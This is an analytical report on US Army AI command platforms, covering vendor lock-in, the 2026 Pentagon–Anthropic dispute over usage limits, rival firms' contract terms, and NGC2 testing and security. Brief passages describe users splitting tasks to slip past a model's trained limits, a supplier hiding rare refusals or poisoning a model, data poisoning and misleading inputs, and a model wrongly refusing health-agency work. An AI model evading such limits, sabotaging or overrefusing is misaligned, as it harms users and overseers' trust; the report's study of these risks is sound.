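All of these companies, however, build on a data layer that Anduril, Palantir and a few partners control. Replacing that layer would be much harder than replacing a planning tool, because everything built on it would have to move while people were still using it. Palantir's Foundry is also part of both MSS and the NGC2 data layer, so the Army couldn't escape a dispute with Palantir by moving work from one platform to the other.

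Competition has limits too. Lynch reports that new requirements outside the merged contracts are open to competition, but that buyers may order from a single source once officials approve a justification. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2025 Palantir won 40% of the unclassified money spent through a simplified purchasing route partly meant to attract newcomers. The sum was only $27 million, so it is weak evidence of dominance, but the route evidently suits established firms too.

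The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the military AI business, argues that many claims about the technology's effectiveness remain untested. A buyer who has never measured how well MSS performs can't tell whether a rival is good enough to replace it. In its complaint about MARS, Palantir asked for a chance to compete with a system that an agency had spent years developing. Any company hoping to replace MSS would need the same chance.

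### A replacement test

The Army could find out how dependent it is on a platform by replacing a small part of it during an exercise. A practice target board from Scarlet Dragon would be suitable, since nobody's safety depends on it.

| Step | What the Army does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Export the data | Moves the board into another firm's software, with its links, edit history and access rules | Hours taken; records, links and restrictions lost |
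| Swap a model | Puts a different language or computer-vision model behind the same screens | Days of rework; functions that stopped; answers that changed |
| Hand over one workflow | Has another firm run it for a week with ordinary soldiers | Retraining time; cost; work that soldiers had to do by hand |

Suppose the supplier exports the board, which has 1,000 targets and 4,000 links to images, reports and approvals. If every target arrives but 1,000 links are missing, the supplier can truthfully report that it exported all the targets, even though a quarter of the links a reviewer needs are gone. Someone from outside the supplier should therefore choose a sample of targets and try to trace each one back to its evidence.

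When the Army replaces one model with another, soldiers should ask both models the same questions, including some with known answers, because a replacement that runs without an error message may still retrieve the wrong reports. The original supplier's engineers should stay out of the room during the handover, because a workflow that needs their help every hour still depends on that supplier. The Army should log each request for help and its cost.

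It should also record the wait for security approval separately from the technical work. If the new firm needs three weeks to rebuild a workflow and a year to get permission to run it, better data formats would barely help, and the Pentagon should start by approving a second supplier in advance.

Orders under the big agreements could require suppliers to take part in the test at a fixed price. Palantir and Anduril would have fair objections, such as the risk of exposing trade secrets to a competitor, but an independent team could handle the transfer. A test of one workflow will also understate how hard it is to move a whole platform, where hundreds of applications may depend on each other. The Army should repeat the test each year with a different workflow. It could begin by publishing how long it took to change the data layer in Hawaii and what broke.

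The Army could use the results to work out when it has to decide. If replacing Anduril's layer took a year of technical work followed by 18 months of approvals, the Army would have to start by the spring of 2029 to finish before the five-year contract ends.

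## Who sets the limits on use, the company or the government

In 2026 the Pentagon set out to replace Anthropic's language model, Claude, because of the company's limits on its use. Anthropic's terms banned using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but he would not accept a supplier's ban on anything the law allows.

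### Where a limit can sit

A company can write limits on use into its contract, or build them into the model and the filters around it. The government can set limits through laws and military orders. Any of these limits works only if somebody notices when a user crosses it, and the company is rarely the one to notice on a classified network.

An AI supplier may see little of how its model is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, describes how the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Once Anthropic supplies the model, it can't read users' questions, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the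 scoring software can't block anything, so the two bans were "purely contractual".

If an analyst broke Anthropic's limits on use, the company would find out only if somebody with access told it or a journalist. It could then complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model. Even asking questions carried a risk. After an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, the Pentagon cited the question as evidence that the company was hostile. The court record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

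Limits trained into a model work without anyone monitoring use, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A user can also get around a trained limit by splitting a task into parts that look harmless. For example, if a user asks only which phones appeared at two addresses, the model has no way to determine whether the owners are foreign soldiers or American protesters.

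| Where the limit sits | Who can see a breach | What can stop the use | Who can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Users and their superiors; the company only if told | A complaint, a lawsuit or refusal to supply the next model | The company and the government together |
| Model's training | The user, who gets a refusal | The model's refusal | The company, in its next model |
| Filter | Whoever runs the filter | A blocked prompt or an alert | Whoever runs the filter |
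| Law or military order | Commanders, military lawyers and inspectors; sometimes courts and Congress | Discipline, prosecution or a court order | Congress for laws; the Pentagon for its own directives |

### How the negotiations failed

Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies on classified networks. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Claude's terms for this work were looser than its commercial terms and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

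The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

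At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to apply the label. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence, but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The Iran campaign began the next day, with Claude still running in the Maven Smart System (MSS).

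The formal decision followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael called the company a "hostile party" and warned that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then told all its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

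### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon used two laws at once, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the first law, section 3252, is narrower and covers the military's own supply chain, and Anthropic went to a federal court in California to challenge the label the Pentagon applied under it. The second comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies to purchasing across the government, and challenges under that act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

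In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no fair chance to respond. Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic did not meet it, reasoning that a supplier does not commit sabotage by openly insisting on certain contract terms.

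The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote the assessment instead. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his six letters to congressional committees.

On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second label while the case went on, partly because the country was at war. After hearing arguments in May, it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, as Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label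 Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The two outcomes can be partly reconciled because the 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person", while section 3252 requires an adversary. That difference is now central to Anthropic's appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives.

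The courts also gave different weight to what Anthropic could do to Claude. Michael first argued that the company might shut the model off during an operation. The California court found undisputed evidence that it could not, and the government's lawyers instead cited the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. That risk is real in principle, because the Pentagon depends on the company for every new model.

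Testing reduces the risk that a new version of Claude will refuse legitimate requests, but can't remove it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it. If a version wrongly refused one legitimate request in 1,000, a test of 500 requests would have about a 61% chance of missing the fault, and a test of 3,000 would have about a 5% chance. A company that wanted to hide a refusal could also make it occur only in rare circumstances that the testers never tried. But these limits apply to any company's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Its remaining concern was distrust of Anthropic, based largely on the company's bargaining and public statements.

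The second case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 that court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The California ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

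### What happened to Claude in MSS

Claude has probably left MSS, though the best evidence comes from the company that runs the platform. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The 180 days ended at the start of September, but on 11 September the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

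A month later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar was in a good position to know, since his company built MSS. He also had a reason to say the switch caused no disruption, because Palantir advertises that its software works with many models.

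The Pentagon does not appear to have said which model or models MSS now uses to answer questions. "No operational impact" could mean that the new answers are as good as Claude's, or only that no function stopped working.

The Pentagon took about seven months to switch models, and in the first weeks it was still using the old one to fight a war. Seven months is fast for classified software, but far too slow to help a commander whose supplier objects to a use in the middle of an operation.

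### The government's case

The government's best argument is that the people who make decisions in war should answer to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money or change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

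A veto would do most harm in an emergency. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the bans. Suppose a headquarters has three minutes to respond to a missile attack and its lawyers disagree about whether the response counts as autonomous warfare. A commander can't spend those minutes on the phone to San Francisco, and can't safely build a defence around software that might need such a call. (The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage terms.)

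If companies set the limits, a platform that combines five companies' models could also come with five lists of banned uses, each with its own definitions. Staff would have to work out which list applied to a task that used all five models. With a single legal standard, commanders and their lawyers can train for one set of rules.

The D.C. Circuit majority also made a safety argument, taking seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that a heavily restricted model might stop unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. The incident at the health agency shows that a safety restriction can block legitimate work. However, that incident involved the commercial model, and Anthropic's two bans on military use were contract terms, which could not make Claude stop.

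All this is a good reason to buy from another company. It is a weaker reason for the supply chain label, because Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon could stop using its products and repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of products other contractors sell to the Pentagon. Judge Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this concern and that existing rules already limit the use of excluded subcontractors.

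### The company's case

Anthropic's first argument, which Amodei made to the Pentagon, was that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do. The company presumably knew more than its customer about how Claude fails, since it had trained and tested the model. The errors described in earlier sections, such as invented unit names and travel times that were off by an hour, are a nuisance when a person reads the draft, but the same kind of error could kill someone if a model fires without review.

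This argument may not hold as models improve. If a later model proved more reliable than soldiers at a narrow task, such as shooting down incoming drones, the ban would have to rest on a moral objection to machines killing people, or on distrust of the military. A contract could address this by setting a test that a model must pass before the ban lifts, but the company and the government would have to agree on who runs the test.

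The argument about surveillance rests on gaps in the law, not on model errors. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The government can legally obtain many separate facts about a person, but for most of history it lacked the staff to combine them for everyone. If an analyst needs an hour to piece together one person's movements, doing this for a million people would take about 500 working years. Software could do it in a few days, and each step might still be legal.

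Anthropic's last argument is that a company may refuse to sell. The government can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said it had many suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic said the label would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. If a refusal can cost a supplier that much, other companies will hesitate to give the Pentagon the warnings it needs when a product isn't fit for a particular job.

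That argument is stronger for a new sale than for an existing one. By February, Claude was part of a platform in daily use, and a sudden withdrawal could have hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Anthropic offered to help with the transition, which addresses much of this concern. Both sides would have been better off settling the question in 2024, before the military depended on the model.

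### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post and published part of the wording the next day. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After critics called the surveillance terms weak, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording in early March that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

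OpenAI also relied on limits outside the contract's list of uses. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. These measures could help OpenAI catch some things that Anthropic could not see, if its staff see the classified prompts and are free to act. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

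Google signed a classified agreement in April that allows its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose", The Information reported. According to that report, the agreement states that the AI is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to veto lawful operations and must help the government adjust the model's safety settings on request. These terms are much more permissive than Google's promise not to work on weapons, which it made after withdrawing from Maven in 2018.

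Less is public about xAI, which makes Grok and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. Axios reported that month that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. It did not mention any added limits like those OpenAI and Google negotiated.

#### A surveillance case

Suppose an Army intelligence unit buys phone location data from a commercial broker without a warrant. It then asks a language model which of 4,000 phones were at three protests outside a base and where their owners live. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company. But agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one, and the law on such purchases is unsettled.

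Under xAI's reported terms, the unit could run the search if the Pentagon's lawyers judged it lawful. OpenAI's original terms were not much stricter, since they banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and the unit could point to some constraint on its search. OpenAI's March wording clearly prohibits the search, because the unit would be tracking the protesters deliberately and with bought data. The wording would protect them less if the unit were looking for a foreign spy and collected their movements by accident.

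Google's wording is harder to apply. The phrase about human oversight may qualify the limit on surveillance as well as the one on weapons, in which case a supervising officer might be enough to make the search acceptable. "Should not be used" is also weaker than "may not". Anthropic's ban covers "mass" surveillance, but the two sides could argue over whether surveillance of 4,000 people qualifies.

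#### A targeting case

Suppose a battalion expects a night attack and a commander switches on a system for six hours. During that time, a language model processes the sensor data, classifies vehicles as enemy launchers and orders drones to hit them, without anyone approving the individual strikes.

Anthropic's terms would forbid this. OpenAI's would forbid it only if a law or Pentagon policy required more human control than the commander had exercised. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment but does not require a person to approve every strike. Running the model only in the cloud might rule out a drone that carries the model on board, but a model in a data centre could still send orders over the network. Whether Google's terms would forbid the strikes depends on whether the commander's decision that evening counts as "appropriate" oversight. xAI's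 terms require only that the strikes be lawful.

If the model instead lists the launchers and an officer approves each one after 20 seconds, all four companies' terms probably allow the strikes, because a person made the decision.

| Terms | Tracking 4,000 protesters | Strikes with no individual approval | Strikes after a 20-second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Barred if this is "mass" surveillance | Barred | Probably allowed |
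| OpenAI, as amended | Barred | Barred only where law or policy requires more control | Allowed |
| Google, as reported | Disputed | Allowed with "appropriate" oversight | Allowed |
| xAI, as reported | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful | Allowed |

The last column is much closer to how people use MSS today. The companies and the Pentagon spent months arguing about weapons that act without a person, but the hurried approvals that critics of military AI describe would comply with even the strictest contract. Anthropic never objected to Claude's part in such work, and Amodei said in February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Military orders or the law would have to set how quickly an officer may approve a target and what evidence the officer must see.

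### Leaving it to Congress

Some lawyers and legislators think the company and the government should not have been settling these questions in a contract. Before the talks collapsed, law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that Congress should set the rules for military AI. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two positions are consistent, because someone can want Congress to overrule a company's terms and still think the Pentagon broke the law when it punished the company for them.

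Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced a bill in March 2026 that would write limits of this kind into law. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, to kill without human authorisation or to launch nuclear weapons.

A law has a practical advantage over a contract because it would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. Switching from Claude to Grok would not change what the Army may do to the 4,000 protesters. A law would also tighten every existing "any lawful use" agreement, since a use that Congress had banned would no longer be lawful. And it would answer the government's strongest objection, because elected officials would have set the limit.

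But Congress is slow, and a law written for the models of 2026 might fit those of 2028 badly. Legislators would also need to define, with numbers or procedures, the vague terms that caused trouble in the contracts, such as "mass" and "human authorisation". A law that required human authorisation without defining what the person must check would still allow the 20-second approval.

Enforcement would depend on Congress asking about classified systems, and its record in the Anthropic case is not encouraging. Hegseth's letters left out the explanation the law required, and the committees did not ask for it. A new law would do more if it made the Pentagon record how its people use these models and give the committees a sample of the records every year.

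## Testing and securing a platform

The Army has to test whether a platform gives correct answers and keeps intruders out, because limits on how the Army may use it ensure neither. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new command network, is the best public example of this testing because officials, auditors and reporters have all described its trials.

### Six tests, starting with the data

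A careful buyer would run the tests below in order, because an early failure makes the later results hard to interpret. If the table of buildings is wrong, a field exercise may show officers making bad decisions without showing why. The pass measures are suggestions, not Army standards.

| Test | Pass measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | No errors in 300 randomly chosen records when people check them against fresh evidence | Records look complete, but nobody knows who last checked them |
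| Model accuracy in local conditions | Recall and precision reach a set level on each kind of terrain where the unit will fight | The supplier offers a single average |
| Person and software together | Staff make fewer serious errors with the software than without it, at wartime pace | Staff work faster, but nobody has counted the errors |
| Whole system in the field | A unit completes its mission with some links cut and no company engineers present | Soldiers improvise repairs or go back to paper |
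| Security | Testers can't open data above their clearance, and the log shows every attempt | Applications join the platform before anyone has checked them |
| Repeat checks after each update | The new version does at least as well as the old one on every important group of cases | The overall score rises while one group's score falls |

Data that passes the first test can still contain errors. If 300 random records contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean nearly 500 errors in a table of 50,000 buildings, so someone still has to check the particular building before a strike.

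The third test is the easiest to do badly. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*, quotes Anduril's account of a live-fire exercise in Colorado, in which soldiers using new artillery software fired 26 missions alongside crews using the older system. According to Anduril, the crews on the older system struggled with delays while those on the new software fired "in seconds". A side-by-side trial is the right design, but this account covers only speed. The Army would learn more by giving both groups some wrong coordinates and counting how many each group caught.

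### Why one approval is not enough

The 18th Airborne Corps made 62 software updates in ten months during one deployment, according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025). That is about one every five days. If each update had a 2% chance of breaking something important, the chance that at least one did so would be about 71%. An approval given on the first day would therefore be weak evidence about the software in use at the end.

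NGC2 probably changes faster. It had more than 40 applications in July 2026, and if each was updated once a month, some part of the platform would change more than once a day on average. Forty applications also form 780 pairs, so nobody can test every combination by hand after each change. In October 2026, the Army hired the nine companies that Ceder lists to build more applications.

An update can also make a model worse for one unit while improving its average performance. Suppose the Army tests a detector on 1,000 vehicles, 900 of them filmed in desert and 100 in jungle. The old version finds 810 in the desert and 80 in the jungle, or 89% overall. The new version finds 855 in the desert and 50 in the jungle, or 90.5% overall. The supplier can truthfully announce an improvement, but a unit in the jungle now misses half the vehicles instead of a fifth.

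The Army should report test results separately for each kind of terrain and keep some test cases secret so that developers can't tune a model to pass them. It also needs to keep the previous version of a model so that a unit can go back to it. Some checks also have to run on a regular schedule, because the weather or the enemy's equipment can change while the software stays the same.

### The security memo of September 2025

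On 5 September 2025, about two months after Anduril won the contract for the NGC2 prototype, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, wrote an internal memo about the prototype's security. He reported "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls", according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

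Anyone with an account on the platform could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. A clerk who ordered fuel could have read secret intelligence about a target, and an investigator could not have found out afterwards because the platform kept no log of what users did. An intruder with a stolen password would have had the same access and left as little trace.

Chiulli also complained that the platform ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more had over 200 each that still needed assessment, though some of those may have been harmless. The larger problem was that the applications were already on the platform. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes Chiulli describing a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

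Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone on 3 October that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may well be true, since the code flaws counted in the memo were in third-party applications.

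In the quoted remarks, Garciga does not explain how the Army repaired access control or logging, and the Army does not appear to have published a retest. In a simple retest, a tester with a low-clearance account would try to open 100 restricted records, and the system would pass if it refused and logged every attempt. Still, the Army's own staff found these faults in an early prototype, before any unit had to use it in combat, when a security review is most useful.

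#### Security checks since the memo

An Army official told Axios that by July 2026 every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining the platform. Army Cyber Command had assessed the platform's defences during the 2025 tests. But GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that after a trial in January and February 2026, the Army's evaluators listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests.

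During one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while people investigated. Isolating an application could stop an intruder from spreading, but a false alarm could leave a unit without a tool during a battle. The Army should measure how often the monitor isolates harmless applications and how well units cope without them.

Security measures can also fail because soldiers can't use them. An early version of the tablet software made troops type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Soldiers in that position are likely to share a login or leave a tablet unlocked. Commanders had the vendors change the software so that soldiers log in once while other controls run in the background. This change makes a captured tablet more dangerous, so testers should check how quickly headquarters can lock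 one.

Garciga also expected the Army to give Palantir's cloud service a "continuous authority to operate", which would let the company release updates faster. Normally, security officials approve a system as it stands and review major changes. Under a continuous authority, they approve the way the supplier tests and monitors its updates. This is sensible for security fixes, because waiting for approval leaves a known flaw open. But a code scan won't show that a detector has become less accurate in the jungle, so accuracy tests have to be part of the same process, and a failed test has to be able to stop a release.

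*Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an Army plan to have AI vet vendors' code in an isolated environment so that new software can join the network sooner. AI can read far more code than a human team, and the isolation limits the damage if the code is malicious. The Army should plant known flaws in sample code and count how many the AI finds, as it would for a human reviewer.

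An enemy may also try to make software give wrong answers without breaking into it, by corrupting the data a model learns from or by showing a working model images or documents designed to mislead it. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss both attacks because they use data no one has tampered with. The buyer can require a record of where the data came from and have an independent team try both attacks in a closed test. In daily use, a sudden change in a model's answers is a reason to investigate if neither the software nor the terrain has changed.

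### From Ivy Sting to Capstone 6

The 4th Infantry Division tested Anduril's version of NGC2 in monthly exercises called Ivy Sting. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives in the third exercise. One piece of software wasn't ready, but the Army had not expected it until January. The score means little unless we know which two objectives the division missed, because failing to print a report would count the same as failing to clear airspace before firing.

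The Army's evaluators concluded that the exercise in January and February 2026 had validated key capabilities, including better AI applications and data-sharing with allies. They noted that it had not stressed the communications equipment to its full capacity, and they left for later events the harder question of how the data layer and the cloud work together over poor connections.

The Army planned a tougher trial for May, in which soldiers would run the system largely on their own and fight each other using electronic warfare and cyberattacks, according to The Washington Times (2026). Having soldiers work unaided matters because a system can look reliable when its engineers are present.

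Project Convergence Capstone 6 followed in July at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. For much of the ten-day event, the division fought a mock enemy, with tanks and snipers firing blanks, and soldiers tracked friendly forces on tablets. Participants tried more than 90 technologies. On 29 July, the day the exercise ended, leaders called it a success and announced that NGC2 was ready to scale, before anyone could have finished evaluating the exercise.

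DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) draws on four days at the exercise and conversations with dozens of soldiers, vendors and officials. It reports that soldiers generally liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications. But hardware overheated, and soldiers cooled the antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Connections also failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed.

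The soldiers also had a new set of drones that did not yet connect to NGC2, Lawrence reported. Their detections presumably had to reach the shared map another way, such as by radio call. The exercise therefore could not show how well NGC2 handles a stream of detections from these drones, although handling such streams is one of the main jobs of a modern targeting system.

Gen. Christopher LaNeve, then acting Army chief of staff, said the Army would drop anything that had not performed as advertised. Officials did not name the products, so outsiders can't check whether the Army dropped the ones that failed.

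The next units will not simply receive what the 4th Infantry Division tested. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reports that the Texas-based corps initially got only the infrastructure and transport layers, which include the servers and antennas. The Army does not appear to have said whether these include the hardware models that overheated. I Corps was to get all four layers, starting with software in October.

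I Corps also faces different conditions from those of the main trials. Anduril's version went through its division tests in Colorado and California, while the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii tested Lockheed Martin's software on older network hardware. Nobody had yet tried Anduril's data layer at division scale in the Pacific, where distances are much greater and the terrain includes jungle. Success at Fort Irwin is a good reason to begin tests in the Pacific, but it can't replace them.

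### Testing against a goal

A test also needs a measurable goal. NGC2 and the Maven Smart System (MSS) are both part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a larger Pentagon effort to connect the command systems of all the services and of allied countries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined CJADC2 in April 2025.

GAO found that after about five years the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its spending on CJADC2 or to track progress. Officials at several combatant commands couldn't explain how their own projects contributed. The team in charge had described CJADC2 as something without a single defined end-state, so no test can show whether the effort as a whole has succeeded or failed.

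In October 2024 the team listed 12 functions that the connected systems should perform, such as keeping track of targets over time. GAO thought the list was clearer but still could not be used to measure progress. The Pentagon could turn target tracking into a test by requiring a system to keep, for example, 95% of its tracks through a 30-minute loss of satellite communications.

The results that officials gave GAO mostly measured volume, which does not show how many targets were correct. Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day after adopting tools from one series of experiments. The 18th Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in one operation and believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds.

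Units also did not share what they had learned. Officers from the corps said other organisations found it hard to copy their approach because nobody had written formal guidelines. A division testing new software could spend a month finding a fault the corps had already fixed. GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework, a way to share lessons and a plan to address the main obstacles, such as excessive secrecy. The Pentagon agreed with two of the recommendations and partly agreed with the third.

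The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) found a related gap that July and recommended minimum standards for releasing new capabilities and common rules for labelling the data that the United States shares with allies. Software uses these labels to decide who may see a record, so even well-built access controls will wrongly grant or deny access if labels are missing or inconsistent.

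In its August 2026 audit of NGC2, GAO approved of how the Army collected soldiers' opinions and changed the design in response. But the Army had no detailed schedule of which units would get the system after fiscal 2027, and no estimate of its total lifetime cost. The Army estimated that equipping the first division alone cost more than $1 billion.

The Pentagon accepted both recommendations. According to Edwards (2026), in *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army Network Modernization*, the Pentagon replied that the Army had since drawn up a schedule to 2032 showing how many units would receive NGC2 each year. A list of the units would also help testers, because the Army could then require a trial in the right climate and with the right equipment before each delivery.

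### Who does the testing

The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which wrote the reports on Ivy Sting, knows the equipment and works directly with the soldiers. But it belongs to the Army, whose leaders have committed to fielding NGC2 quickly. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said in July that the biggest danger to national security was "not moving fast enough". Delay does put soldiers at risk if they have to keep using an old network, but testers who answer to the same leaders may find it hard to recommend one.

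The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), now the Super Intelligence Office, ran the experiments that Central Command credited for its tenfold increase. It held them about every three months on working military networks with live data, which makes trials more realistic, and recommended successful tools for wider use. The office also oversees MSS, so it has a stake in the results when it tests that platform.

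The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to be independent of both. Congress created it because of concerns that the services were not testing weapons adequately or telling Congress enough, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). It oversees tests of whether equipment meets its specifications and is useful in combat. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

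Hegseth's official reason was that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The order would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). That is more than $6 million for each of the 48 staff positions cut, so most of the savings had to come from elsewhere, presumably contractors. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research organisation, received notice to end all its work for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

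The office later regained some of its civilian positions, as figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show.

| Authorised civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Even so, the office had nearly four programmes for each civilian position in January 2026, up from about three before the cuts. GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But staff reported that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, and feared that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded faults. Stopping one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

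These figures do not count AI work separately, so its losses are hard to measure. The cyber team has nearly recovered, which should help with security tests. The land team, which would normally be the one to examine an Army command system, has lost about three-quarters of its positions. The loss of expertise may hurt AI testing more than these figures show, because a tester who knows tanks can't easily judge whether a detector's test images resemble the place where a unit will fight.

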